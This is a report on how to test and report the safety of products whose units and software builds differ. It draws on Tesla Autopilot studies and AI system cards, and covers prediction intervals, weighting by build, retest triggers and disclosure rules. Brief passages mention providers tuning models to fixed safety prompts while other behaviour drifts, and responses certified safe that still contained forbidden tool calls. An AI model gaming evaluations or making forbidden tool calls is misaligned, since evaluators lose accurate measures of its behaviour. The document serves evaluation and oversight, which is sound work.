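Ecologists call a closely related mistake *pseudoreplication*, a term from *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984). Hurlbert imagines a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different speeds at depths of 1 and 10 meters in a lake. The researcher puts all eight bags of leaves for each depth at a single spot. A significant difference between the two sets of bags would be evidence only that those two spots differ, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

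Ten runs on one car per release show how Car 2 differs from Car 1, but not how release 2020.12 differs from release 2020.4.1. Eight bags at one spot per depth have the same problem. Hurlbert's researcher should spread the bags over several spots at each depth, even if that leaves only one or two per spot, and a tester should likewise spread the runs over several cars per release.

The mistake is easy to make. Hurlbert checked 176 experimental studies and found it in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics (methods, such as significance tests, for drawing conclusions beyond the sample).

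A test with one unit per build can still be useful, though. Twenty years later, Hurlbert pointed out that some experiments without replicated treatments still allow a valid test of the treatment. A plausible example for software is an experiment in which one robot switches between two builds many times in random order. The result would be sound for that robot but only weak evidence about others.

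### Whether every factor should be random

Psychologists routinely treat people as a random factor, but Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* that few do the same for the stimuli, tasks and research sites they also want to generalize over. This can greatly increase false positives, and it leads researchers to make broad verbal claims that have little to do with their statistical results. The same criticism applies to safety tests. The claim "Model 3s often miss lane departures" covers other cars, releases, roads and weather, but its margin of error may cover only repeated runs of one car on one track.

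*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), a published reply, rejects this diagnosis. It argues that Yarkoni's approach requires researchers to define every possible way of measuring a concept, which is impossible for the hypothetical concepts that psychologists study. It adds that researchers already have two established ways to judge how far a claim generalizes: trying to refute the claim, or looking for evidence that confirms it.

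Yarkoni's approach is better for units of a product. A manufacturer could list every car on a given release, and a tester could draw a random sample from the list, so the larger group is well defined. The reply's objection is much stronger for "dangerous road situations" or "harmful requests", which nobody can list, and for releases that don't exist yet. In those cases, trying to refute a claim makes more sense than calculating a margin of error. One Model 3 that steers into the cones refutes the claim that every Model 3 avoids them, however the tester chose the car.

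### Predicting one more car

If the cars are a random sample, a *confidence interval* for the mean gives a plausible range for the average of all the cars, and a *prediction interval* gives a range for the next single car. People often quote the confidence interval when they need the prediction interval, which is always wider.

On the highway, the average time before a hands-on-wheel alert was 32.3 seconds for Car 1, 30.2 for Car 2 and 33.0 for Car 3. The mean of these three averages is 31.8 seconds, and their standard deviation, s, is 1.46. With k cars, the formulas are:

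confidence interval = mean ± t × s × √(1/k)

prediction interval = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The extra 1 under the root accounts for the next car's difference from the fleet's average, which would remain even if the tester knew that average exactly. For three cars, t is 4.30, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28.2 to 35.5 seconds and the 95% prediction interval from 24.6 to 39.1.

Testing more cars narrows the two intervals very differently. The table assumes that the standard deviation stays at 1.46 seconds.

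| Cars tested | Margin for the fleet's average | Margin for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±3.6 seconds | ±7.2 seconds |
| 10 | ±1.0 | ±3.5 |
| 30 | ±0.5 | ±3.0 |
| 1,000 | ±0.1 | ±2.9 |

Testing more than about ten cars hardly narrows the prediction interval, because most of the remaining width comes from real variation between cars. Only the manufacturer can reduce that variation, by making the cars more alike.

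Both intervals assume that the tested cars were picked at random from a group and that the next car comes from the same group. Bauchwitz and Cummings describe their cars as randomly selected, but they could choose only from cars that owners in one part of North Carolina were renting out during two weeks in March 2020. Each of the three cars also ran a different release on the highway. The prediction interval therefore applies, at best, to another rental car from the same place and time, with whatever release it happened to have.

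Both intervals also assume that the cars' averages follow a normal distribution, and three cars are too few to check that. If one car in ten waited a minute before alerting the driver, a sample of three would include none of them 73% of the time, and the formula would then give a one-minute wait almost no probability.

A tester who doesn't assume a normal distribution can use a simpler rule. If k cars and the next one are all picked at random from the same group, the next car's result falls between the lowest and highest of the k results with probability (k − 1) / (k + 1). With three cars, the next one has only a 50% chance of landing between 30.2 and 33.0 seconds. Raising that chance to 95% takes 39 test cars.

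The choice of summary also affects the prediction interval. Autopilot waits longer between alerts at lower speeds, and slow traffic stretched several of the intervals beyond 40 seconds. Car 2, which had only 17 intervals, once gave an alert after 11 seconds. Without that alert, its average would have been 31.4 seconds. Such outliers barely affect the medians, which were 31.7, 31.2 and 31.8 seconds. The medians give a prediction interval of 30.0 to 33.2 seconds.

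Most of the width of the original interval thus came from traffic and one odd alert. A new car that averaged 25.4 seconds, the figure Tesla's documentation implies, would fall inside the interval from the averages but far outside the interval from the medians.

### Weighting builds by their share of the fleet

A claim about the whole fleet has to weight each build's result by its installed share. Suppose a fleet runs three builds:

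| Build | Share of the fleet | Failure rate | Contribution to the fleet's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 1% | 0.7 points |
| Middle | 25% | 2% | 0.5 points |
| New | 5% | 20% | 1.0 point |
| Whole fleet | 100% | | 2.2% |

Averaging the three failure rates without weights would give 7.7%, more than three times the true rate. Testing only the most common build would give 1%, less than half the true rate. The weighted rate is right for the fleet, but it can also mislead, because the newest build is on one car in 20 and causes 45% of the failures. Those cars have a failure rate of 20%, so the tester should report the rate for each build alongside the average.

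A rate for the whole fleet needs a date, because the share of cars running each build changes quickly during a rollout. If the new build spread to half the cars and the other builds stayed in the same proportions to each other, the fleet's rate would be 10.6%, although no build had become worse.

Shares of cars also only approximate shares of use. If cars on the new build drove twice as many miles as the others, the rate weighted by miles would be about 3.0% of situations rather than 2.2%. For a hosted model, the natural weight is the share of requests, and one popular endpoint can easily matter more than ten small ones.

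A tester can't always get every build. Suppose the new build in the table were unavailable. The other two together contribute 1.2 percentage points to the fleet's failure rate, and the 5% of cars running the new build could fail anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. The fleet's rate must therefore lie between 1.2% and 6.2%, whatever the new build's rate is. Outsiders often don't know what share of the fleet runs each build. In that case, they should publish the separate rates and leave the fleet figure to someone who knows the shares.

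### When two builds can count as one

Fleets can run dozens of builds, and many will behave almost identically. Pooling those builds gives the tester more units per group, but it first requires evidence that they are alike. A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small or noisy test will usually produce that result even when the builds differ.

An *equivalence test* assumes that two builds differ by a harmful amount unless the data show otherwise. Before testing, the tester sets a margin, the largest difference that would be harmless. The builds pass if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within the margin. Suppose one build fails 1 percentage point more often than another, the standard error of the difference is 1 point and the margin is 3 points. The interval is 1 ± 1.645, or −0.6 to 2.6, which lies between −3 and 3, so the builds pass.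 The test uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% risk of error.

Significance and equivalence are separate questions, as these invented cases with the same 3-point margin illustrate:

| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 point | −0.6 to 2.6 | no | yes |
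| 1 point | 3 points | −3.9 to 5.9 | no | no |
| 1 point | 0.4 points | 0.3 to 1.7 | yes | yes |
| 4 points | 1 point | 2.4 to 5.6 | yes | no |

The multiplier of 1.645 is for large samples. If the standard error of 1 point came from only three cars that each ran both builds, the multiplier would be 2.92, the interval would run from −1.9 to 3.9, and the builds would fail the test. With ten cars, the multiplier would be 1.83 and the builds would pass. The test also requires many runs. If each build fails about 10% of its runs, a standard error of 1 point requires about 1,800 independent runs per build.

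A margin of 3 percentage points may be far too wide for rare, serious failures. For a build that fails 1% of the time, this margin would allow a replacement that fails nearly four times as often.

Two builds can also have the same average even when they perform differently on some units. If an update makes cars with an older chip 5 points worse and cars with a newer chip 5 points better, a sample with equal numbers of each will show no change on average. The tester should check the results for each chip generation, and for each kind of serious failure, before pooling them.

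Equivalence between successive builds also doesn't show that the last build is equivalent to the first. If each of five updates raises the failure rate by 1 percentage point, each new build could pass an equivalence test against the one before it, even though the last is 5 points worse than the original. The tester can prevent this by comparing every new build with the most recent fully tested build.

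### Carrying a result over to the next build

A sample of today's units cannot include next month's software, so whether today's result will still hold then is a question of *projectibility*. Reynolds (2026) uses this term in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* to mean whether the evidence justifies extending a result from particular observed cases to particular unobserved ones.

The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the color word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". The two claims imply different colors for all other emeralds, and we can't tell from the observations which claim is right.

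Claims like the one about grue emeralds are quite realistic for software. If every car on release 1 steers around the cones, the results fit both "these cars avoid cones" and "these cars avoid cones until they get release 2". Another thousand such runs on release 1 would fit both equally well. To choose between them, the tester has to run release 2 or know what it changed.

Reynolds proposes a written comparison of the test and the claim on five points. Here is how it might look for the lane-shift test:

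| | What the researchers tested | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Car 1 on release 2020.4.1 | any Model 3 on a later release |
| Cases | one layout of seven cones | roadworks in general |
| Conditions | 25 mph, dry, daylight | ordinary driving |
| Outcome | steered around the cones | won't crash |
| Period | March 2020 | the following year |

All five rows differ, and each difference needs its own evidence. For the last row, Reynolds argues that an unchanged product name is not enough to show that a result applies to a later build. The evaluator can hold back data from a later period and check whether the earlier results predicted it, or state in advance which changes will lead to a retest.

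Even if all five rows match, combining two sound results can give a wrong answer. In one of Reynolds' examples, AI systems with higher benchmark scores write legal drafts with fewer defects, and lawyers catch 90% of the defects on average. Combining these findings would overstate the quality of the best systems' final documents if those systems mostly fail by leaving out an important case. A missing case is harder to notice than an invented citation, so lawyers would catch fewer than 90% of those systems' defects.

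An update to one part of a system can cause the same problem. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of dangerous requests and a filter blocks 90% of those answers, so 1% of dangerous requests get a harmful answer. An update then halves the model's rate to 5%. An evaluator who retests only the model would expect the system's rate to fall to 0.5%. But if the remaining harmful answers are subtler and the filter blocks only 60% of them, the system's rate rises to 2%, twice what it was before the update.

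Reynolds' method gives the evaluator a list of gaps but no estimate of how much each one matters. Reynolds rejects a single projectibility score because one number would hide which gap is the problem. That seems right for a report, but someone who has to decide whether to retest also needs to measure what the update changed.

### Measuring what an update changed

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest a simple statistic for this, the share of requests whose outcome differs between two consecutive versions:

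D = probability that version t and version t + 1 choose different outcomes for the same request

An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a person or authorizing a payment. Suppose an evaluator sends the same 1,000 requests to both versions of a model:

| | New version answers | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version answers | 880 | 20 |
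| Old version refuses | 20 | 80 |

Both versions refuse 10% of the requests, so comparing refusal rates would show no change. But 40 requests have a different outcome, so D is 4%. If the 20 newly answered requests ask for help with weapons and the 20 newly refused ones are harmless, the update has made the model worse on both sets.

Abbas and colleagues note that a value of D above zero isn't necessarily bad, since the update may have fixed something. D is mainly useful for identifying requests that a person should look at. It also doesn't measure changes in the content of an answer. If both versions answer a medical question and only the new one gets the dose wrong, D stays the same, so they recommend scoring correctness separately.

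Two runs of the same version can also differ by chance. If a model refuses a borderline request half the time, two runs will disagree on that request half the time. The evaluator should run the old version twice and use the rate of disagreement between those runs as a baseline. If the baseline is 3%, a D of 4% is weak evidence of a change.

The results also depend on which requests the evaluator chooses. Abbas and colleagues advise testing each update on a permanent regression set, which makes versions comparable, and on a fresh set that reflects new kinds of use. The fresh set can reveal problems nobody had thought of when choosing the permanent one, and a developer can't have tuned the model to it. If the permanent set consists mostly of hard requests, D will be higher than in ordinary traffic, and the evaluator shouldn't present it as the share of users' requests that changed.

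### Which changes should lead to a retest

Rules on AI often require a new evaluation after a "material" or "substantial" change but don't define either term. Abraham and Bucknall, who compiled the Silent Updates Scorecard, propose replacing them with three triggers.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
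| Drift | A measurable change in behavior across a large set of prompts, such as how often the output follows a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search tools, routing, computing budget or similar parts | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The component trigger is the most useful of the three for outsiders, because it doesn't depend on anyone judging whether the change matters. A capability trigger with a threshold of five points would have missed the 3% drop from Anthropic's word limit in Claude Code, but the component trigger would have required a log entry.

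The capability trigger is partly circular, because a provider has to run a benchmark to find out whether it must run the full evaluation. Linking the three triggers could avoid this. Any change to a component would require a quick test for drift, and any clear drift would require the capability and safety tests. This would be stricter than Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, which requires only disclosure when a component changes.

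They leave open how large a change should count, which they regard as a value judgment. They also warn that providers could tune their systems to the fixed prompts while behavior on other prompts drifts, and suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones. Their scheme suits hosted services best, because when anyone can download and modify a model's weights, it is hard to say who should report the change.

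### Full retests or regression tests

Repeating the full evaluation after every update would be the safest rule, but few evaluators could do it. In the study of simulated driving software described earlier, running the full set of tests on all 11 new configurations, one after another, would take 27 days. Hosted models would also need frequent retesting. At the rates of suspected change that two tracking studies found, the 16 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b would change between 14 and 38 times a year.

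Full retests can also delay repairs. Tesla began sending out its fix for the blank rear-view camera one day after learning of the fault. Retesting for a month first would have left drivers with the faulty release for another month.

A targeted regression test covers only past failures and the behavior that the update might have affected. It is quick, and because it runs both builds on the same cases, it can detect fairly small changes. But somebody has to guess what the update might affect. A regression test on cars with the newer computer would have missed Tesla's camera fault, however many runs it included.

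Suppose, for example, that a product gets 40 updates, two of which contain a serious fault. A full test takes 100 hours and finds 95% of such faults. A regression test takes five hours, finds 70%, and raises a false alarm for one in ten updates without a serious fault. Every alarm leads to a full test.

| Plan | Hours of testing | Serious faults missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Full test after every update | 4,000 | 0.1 |
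| Regression test first, full test after an alarm | 720 | 0.67 |

The full tests find 0.57 more faults but take 3,280 more hours, or about 5,800 hours per extra fault. That is too long to spend finding a badly formatted answer. If the fault makes a car steer into roadworks, 5,800 hours of automatic simulation is worth running, though the same time on a test track might not be.

A good record lowers the expected number of faults, but updates still need testing. If ten updates in a row have passed, the earlier bound for ten good units still allows up to 26% of updates to be faulty. That bound also assumes updates are random draws from one group, which is false because a new perception system is far riskier than a new menu. Harrington and Nagarajan found that collision warnings were consistent across Tesla's switch to cameras alone, which is better evidence than ten minor updates would be.

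For most products, a sensible plan is to run a regression test on each chip generation after every update, with some fresh cases each time. The evaluator should run a full test after any alarm, after any change to the model's weights or a car's perception software, and at least once in a fixed period, such as a year. Until a build has passed at least the regression test, the evaluator should list it as untested, even if its name and version number suggest a minor change.

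## Stating the variance in a safety report

Even if a test is sound, reporting one score for a product whose units differ can mislead readers. Many reports leave out even the ordinary margin of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers can sometimes calculate a missing margin from the published scores, but nobody can work out afterwards which build a unit ran if the tester didn't record it.

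### What every report should contain

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The population the claim covers, such as "2022 Model 3s with Hardware 3 on release 2026.8.6.1" | Otherwise they will apply the result to everything with the same name |
| How the tester chose the units | Cars from one garage, or endpoints that use the same serving software, may share a fault |
| The builds tested, and each one's share of the fleet or of requests | A result for a build that 5% of cars run says little about the other 95% |
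| Units per build and trials per unit, including trials that crashed or that the tester discarded | "100 trials" could mean one car 100 times or 100 cars once |
| A result for every unit | Readers can check the calculations and see whether one unit causes most of the failures |
| The standard deviation within units and between units, with intervals | A product that varies from run to run needs a different remedy from one with a few bad copies |
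| The worst unit, and its result in a second test | Some customer has that unit or one like it |
| Differences between units that the test couldn't separate | Otherwise readers will pick a cause themselves, usually the software |
| The dates of the first and last trials | Readers can look up which builds were current |
| The change that would void the result | Readers know when to stop relying on it |

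The result for every unit is probably the most valuable item to report. Bauchwitz and Cummings made several statistical mistakes in their Tesla study, but readers can correct them because the paper gives the counts for each car. Readers could not have done this from averages and test statistics alone.

Reports often omit crashed trials. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and testing AI agents. None reports, alongside the main score, how many runs failed, crashed or were skipped. In 31 of the 51 cases examined, the code drops such runs without counting them, and in 11 it mixes them into the score. Suppose an endpoint times out on 100 of 1,000 questions and answers 810 of the other 900 correctly. Its score is 90% if the report drops the timeouts and 81% if it counts them as wrong, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell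 which rule applied.

With very few units, the interval for the standard deviation between them is too wide to be useful. The report should state this, because a standard deviation given without an interval makes the variation across the fleet seem well measured.

### The three-car highway result in two versions

Here is a poor summary of the highway test in the 2020 Tesla study:

> Autopilot on the Tesla Model 3 failed in 4.7% of highway test cycles (7 of 149; 95% confidence interval 2.3% to 9.4%). Reliability varied significantly between vehicles, and the newest software performed worst.

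The numbers are right, but the passage is misleading. None of the cars had a failure rate near 4.7%, since two never failed and the third failed in 30% of its cycles. The interval treats the 149 cycles as independent, so it is far too narrow for a claim about "the Tesla Model 3". The last clause is based on a single car, but most readers will take it to mean that the software caused the failures. The passage also gives no date, so it seems to describe cars on sale today.

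A better version is longer:

In March 2020, Bauchwitz and Cummings rented three 2018 Tesla Model 3s from private owners in North Carolina and drove each one ten times along 5.2 miles of Interstate 540 on Autopilot. Car 2 did something unsafe, such as running onto the rumble strip, in seven of its ten runs, while Cars 1 and 3 did so in none. The study's main text says Cars 1, 2 and 3 ran releases 2020.8.1, 2020.12 and 2020.4.1, but an appendix lists them differently. The share of Model 3s on each release is unknown. Car 2 also had a newer chip, all-wheel drive, a different acceleration mode and a recent fast charge, so the test can't show whether the software, one of these differences or a fault in the car caused the failures. The standard deviation of the failure rate between cars was 40 percentage points, including any effect of the software, but three cars are too few to estimate this figure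 for other Model 3s. The results describe only these cars on the days of the test and give no failure rate for the Model 3 or for any release. An update to any of the cars voids that car's result.

This passage leaves out the standard deviation within each car because, for a pass-or-fail result, each car's count already determines it. It also leaves out results from a second test of Car 2 because there was no second test.

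A writer with room for one sentence could write, "In March 2020, one of three rented Model 3s failed seven of ten highway runs and the other two failed none, but the cars ran different software and the cause is unknown."

### A system-card entry in two versions

A system card is the safety report that an AI developer publishes with a model. Suppose that a developer offers a language model, Model M, through its own API, a chat app and a cloud company. The poor entry reads:

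> Model M is highly resistant to misuse. It gives harmful answers to only 0.6% of dangerous requests, down from 1.5% for the previous model.

The better entry begins with a table. All the numbers are invented.

| | Developer's API | Chat app | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | m-2026-10-28 | m-2026-10-28 | m-2026-10-28, according to the company |
| System prompt | none | version 12 | none |
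| Filter | none | version 7 | the company's own, version unknown |
| Share of requests | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Harmful answers | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 12 of 2,000 (0.6%) | 24 of 2,000 (1.2%) |
| 95% interval | 2.0% to 4.4% | 0.3% to 1.4% | 0.6% to 2.2% |
| Standard deviation between repeat runs | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |
| Requests resent after an error | 4 | 0 | 31 |

The text below it reads:

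> From 2 to 9 November 2026, the developer sent the same 500 dangerous requests to each service four times. The intervals account for repeated answers to the same request being similar. The average rate of harmful answers, weighted by requests, is 2.0%. Among six internal snapshots tested without filters, the highest rate was 4.5%, from a snapshot customers can't use. Each service ran a different build, so the results can't separate the effect of the build from other differences between the services. If a service gets a new snapshot, system prompt or filter, these results no longer apply to it.

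The 0.6% in the poor entry comes from the chat app, the safest of the three services. The entry omits that more than half of all requests go to a service with five times that rate. The comparison with the previous model could also be false. If the old figure of 1.5% came from the API, the rate there has doubled.

A real entry should also name the version of the usage policy that the graders applied, since a policy change can reclassify an acceptable answer as harmful. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine developers they sampled ties its policy to particular model versions.

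The entry also needs an end date for each service. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it for about 11 months. A developer that archived the safety entry when it retired the model would have left Bedrock's customers without an entry for a model they could still use.

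### Average, worst unit or maximum

The headline figure for Model M could be the average (2.0%), the figure for the worst service (3.0%) or the maximum over snapshots (4.5%). All three are correct, and each suits a different decision.

The average is best for estimating total harm. If the three services receive a million dangerous requests a month, they give about 20,000 harmful answers. But the average changes whenever customers move between services, and it can hide a serious weakness. Tesla's *Article 39*, a public dashboard of evidence for a European approval, reports about 233,000 tests of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system on fixed routes in six European cities. The system passed 99.0% of them. But in one group of daytime results, apparently from a single city, it passed only 77% of the tests of leaving a highway (87 of 113).

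The worst unit matters most when someone can choose it. A person who wants dangerous instructions can try all three of Model M's services and use the weakest, so 3.0% is a better headline figure for misuse than the average. Car buyers can't test every car and pick one, but the worst car still shows how bad an unlucky purchase could be.

The worst result depends on how many units the tester tried. Suppose 30 identical cars each fail 10% of their runs on average, and each makes ten runs. There is an 89% chance that at least one car will fail three or more of its runs, and a report could present that car as defective. The checklist therefore includes a second test. A car with a real defect will probably do badly again, while one that was unlucky will usually fail about 10% of its runs.

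The maximum over snapshots is useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because underestimating a dangerous capability is usually worse than overestimating it. If an earlier snapshot could do something dangerous, the final one may be able to do it too with better prompting. Anthropic reports some dangerous-capability results for Claude Opus 4.7 this way, including results from snapshots without safeguards, which are relevant because safeguards can fail.

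OpenAI does something similar in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The card's summary describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". That is the right basis for deciding how strong the protections must be, but it isn't an estimate of what an ordinary customer's copy will do.

The maximum score also tends to rise as more snapshots are tested. If ten snapshots are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. If the next system card reports the maximum of only three snapshots, an equally capable new model could look slightly worse than the old one. The developer should state how many snapshots it tested and report the released snapshot's own score alongside the maximum.

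Reporting the maximum score is cautious only when a high score means danger. A high refusal rate means safety, so the cautious choice is to report the minimum. A developer that reported the highest refusal rate of ten snapshots would be reporting its best result.

Most system cards should use the worst service's result as the headline figure for misuse, and the highest result from any service to determine whether a threshold has been crossed. They should report the average in the same paragraph as both figures.

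### What recent system cards identify

Companies often release one model in several configurations, so a system card needs to state which one each result describes. In September 2026, Anthropic published a single system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Its summary credits both with the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company has released and compares both with Claude Mythos 5. It then compares only Mythos 5.1 with Claude Opus 5. This wording is sensible, but a Fable 5.1 customer has to notice the change of name.

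The names are easy to mix up. In the changelog of its June 2026 card for the previous pair, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The same card also has a good example of making clear which version a claim covers. Anthropic judges that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5" could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological threats.

Abraham and Bucknall report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro card uses the name of the model family, as do Meta's and xAI's cards. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists changes in refusal rates and other safety scores relative to Gemini 3 Pro. These comparisons are useful, but a small change is hard to interpret unless both scores come from named snapshots with the same filters.

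These gaps aren't due to a lack of testing. Seven of the nine developers in the sample publish numerical safety results, and six compare the safety of successive versions. Only Anthropic named the snapshot it tested, though doing so takes just one line in a results table.

### ANCAP's rating for the Model 3

Car-safety ratings have long dealt with products that come in several variants. *Tesla Model 3*, a rating sheet from ANCAP, which rates new cars for Australia and New Zealand, lists three variants of the car. It has separate symbols for the variant tested, the variants the rating covers and those it doesn't. It also gives the earliest build date (September 2023), the publication date (May 2025) and the rating's expiry date (December 2031), and notes that the tested car was left-hand drive.

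This sheet is better than most AI system cards because a buyer can see that the rating for one variant extends to others and that a car built in August 2023 needs a different rating. One flaw is that it describes the tested car as a five-door sedan and every variant on sale as a four-door.

The important omission is the software version. Automatic braking and lane support account for 27 of the 63 points for protecting pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Together with speed assistance and driver monitoring, they also account for 17 of the 18 points for "safety assist". Tesla can change all of these functions by wireless update. The omission hardly matters for crash protection, because an update can't change the strength of the doors.

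The tested car scored 0.35 out of 2 for driver monitoring. A later update could raise or lower that score, but the rating would stay the same until 2031 unless ANCAP revised it. ANCAP could fix most of this problem by printing the software release and marking which scores depend on it. It could then retest only those functions after a major update, without crashing another car.

### Tesla's evidence for Full Self-Driving

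Tesla's dashboard has far more data than any track test could provide. It compares cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD) with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic braking. The FSD cars drove 1.9 billion miles in North America from January to October 2025. Their rate of major collisions off the highway was 40% to 69% lower than that of the manually driven cars, depending on the type of road. Major collisions are those that set off an airbag or similar restraint.

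The report follows much of the checklist. Tesla gives the number of collisions, the miles, the dates and a confidence interval for each type of road, and it limits the FSD results to cars with Hardware 4. It also explains, more candidly than many academic papers do, that the fleet-wide studies don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and so don't establish cause and effect.

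Tesla splits its results by road type, region, type of driving and period, and the fixed-route results also by weather and time of day, but none of the tables is split by software version. The software changed a lot over this time. Version 13 arrived at the end of 2024, and Tesla's European test data includes a switch from version 13 to version 14 around October 2025.

Tesla nevertheless suggests that software updates explain a fall in the rate of major collisions with FSD on urban collector roads, which carry traffic within towns. The rate fell from 0.67 per million miles in 2024 to 0.38 in 2025, while the rate for manually driven cars hardly changed. Tesla's explanation is plausible, but FSD mileage also grew about 4.5 times between the two years, so the mix of drivers, roads and conditions may have changed too. Comparing versions within the same months would provide much stronger evidence.

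FSD's collision record on local streets shows why the split matters. From January to September 2025, FSD cars had 34 major collisions there in 69 million miles, or 0.49 per million miles. In October they had 15 in 13 million miles, or 1.16 per million, slightly above the rate for manually driven cars. Version 14 might have been worse on local streets, or the increase might have been chance. The rate on urban collector roads fell that month, and among 16 quarterly figures, the chance of finding at least one jump this large is roughly one in ten. Anyone with the version numbers could investigate further, but the published data combines the versions.

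On local roads in Europe, automatic braking in Teslas activated slightly more often with FSD than in manual driving (683 versus 654 times per million miles). Tesla points out that the FSD estimate is imprecise, partly because it rests on only 37 activations and partly because it mixes software versions. That objection is fair, but the favorable results for the North American fleet may mix versions too.

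Some of the intervals are also much too narrow. Tesla puts the rate of hard cornering with FSD off the highways in North America at between 364.54 and 364.70 events per 1,000 miles. That range reflects only the random noise in counting 81 million events, not the differences between cars, drivers and weeks, which are surely larger. For automatic braking on highways, Tesla found that daily counts with FSD were 13 times as variable as counting noise alone would make them. Results for individual cars, or at least the standard deviation between them, would give a more realistic interval.

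The dashboard also highlights that FSD caused no collisions in about 994,000 miles of European testing. We would expect manually driven Teslas in Europe to have about one collision over that distance on the same mix of roads. Even if FSD were no safer than those drivers, there would be a 35% chance of seeing none. The record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that FSD is safer, especially since trained test drivers were at the wheel. A report that gives a count of zero should always add the highest rate compatible with it, which here is about three collisions per million miles.

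### What reporting standards ask for

Ortin's *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a standard for evaluating language models in software engineering, comes close to the checklist for a single endpoint. He asks evaluators to report the model's exact identifier, the provider, the date and time, any snapshot information, the number of runs, a measure of spread and a confidence interval. He also asks for the prompts, the settings and the test version.

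His example shows that the first of these is hard for a hosted model. In September 2026 he ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 30 times on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It solved 93.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. He identified the snapshot only as the online API "as available on that date". This is honest and probably the best a customer could do, but nobody can return to that build later.

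The standard also has no place to report differences between units. Ortin uses "stability" for the spread between repeated runs under the same conditions, so his figure of 1.1 points describes one provider's service during one set of runs. If another company hosted the same model and cut off long answers, its results could be equally stable but much lower. For a model with several hosts, an evaluator should fill in the form once per endpoint and add a line for the standard deviation between endpoints.

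In *Rollout Cards*, Masters and colleagues ask evaluators to publish the full record of each run, including the agent's actions, the tool results, the timing and any failures. They also ask for the rule that turned the record into a score, with a "drops manifest" that lists what the rule used, filtered out or ignored. They rescored old results under different rules. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning tasks, changing only the definition of a pass lowered the pass rate from 34.2% to 13.3%. That gap is larger than most differences between hosts, so two evaluators who test different endpoints need to use the same rule.

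Full records can also reveal safety problems that a score misses. In one public set of results on tool safety, 20.6% of the responses that the original test certified as safe included a forbidden tool call.

STREAM, a 2025 standard for reports on chemical and biological capabilities, sets out what developers should disclose about an evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall treat it as part of a wider effort to improve such reports. They also ask whether outsiders can connect a report to the system that customers use, which good reporting alone can't establish.

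The two standards from 2026 would work well together, though neither makes up for a missing build log. Ortin's form is short enough to include in every paper, and rollout cards preserve the evidence behind it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires documentation and monitoring for general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice adds measures on documenting models and reporting updates. The European Commission has suggested defining a "substantial" change by a threshold based on computing power, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning. A new filter or system prompt needs almost no computing power, even though it can quickly change what a model refuses.

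California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A developer could reasonably argue that a new system prompt isn't a substantial modification of the model.

In 2021, the US regulator NHTSA ordered manufacturers to include in their crash reports the version of the automated driving or driver-assistance system in each car. It let them mark that entry as confidential, which Tesla regularly did. NHTSA could therefore compare crash reports by version, but outside researchers generally could not.

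Recall notices can include software versions, which crash data leave out. When Tesla recalled cars in 2026 because of the blank rear-view camera, its public filing named both the faulty release and the affected computer. Publishing version numbers is therefore possible, and it helped owners find out whether they needed the fix. Including them in crash data would be just as useful, because researchers could use them to spot a bad release before a recall.

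### Why developers withhold build details

Abraham and Bucknall predict that AI companies will resist stricter disclosure because it would cost money, expose them to more audits and make it harder to change a system quietly. The concern about cost is reasonable, because a company that changes its filters every day can't write a new system card each time.

A company could publish an automatic log that gives the date, the service and the filter's new version number for each change. This would take almost no work, and the full safety test could wait for larger changes. Abraham and Bucknall note that aviation, medicine and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes, and companies in those industries still update their products.

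Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold a build's content than its name. A competitor learns nothing about how a filter works from the name "Filter version 7". A model's numerical precision reveals a little more, because it is a clue to the host's costs. But Together AI publishes the precision of each model and still competes with hosts that don't.

Security is the most serious objection. If a company announces that it has just replaced a filter, attackers know when to look for new weaknesses. A detailed description could also help them get around the new filter. The company could delay the public entry by a few weeks and give regulators or trusted evaluators the details at once. It should still tell customers immediately that the old safety results no longer apply, since they may be relying on those results.

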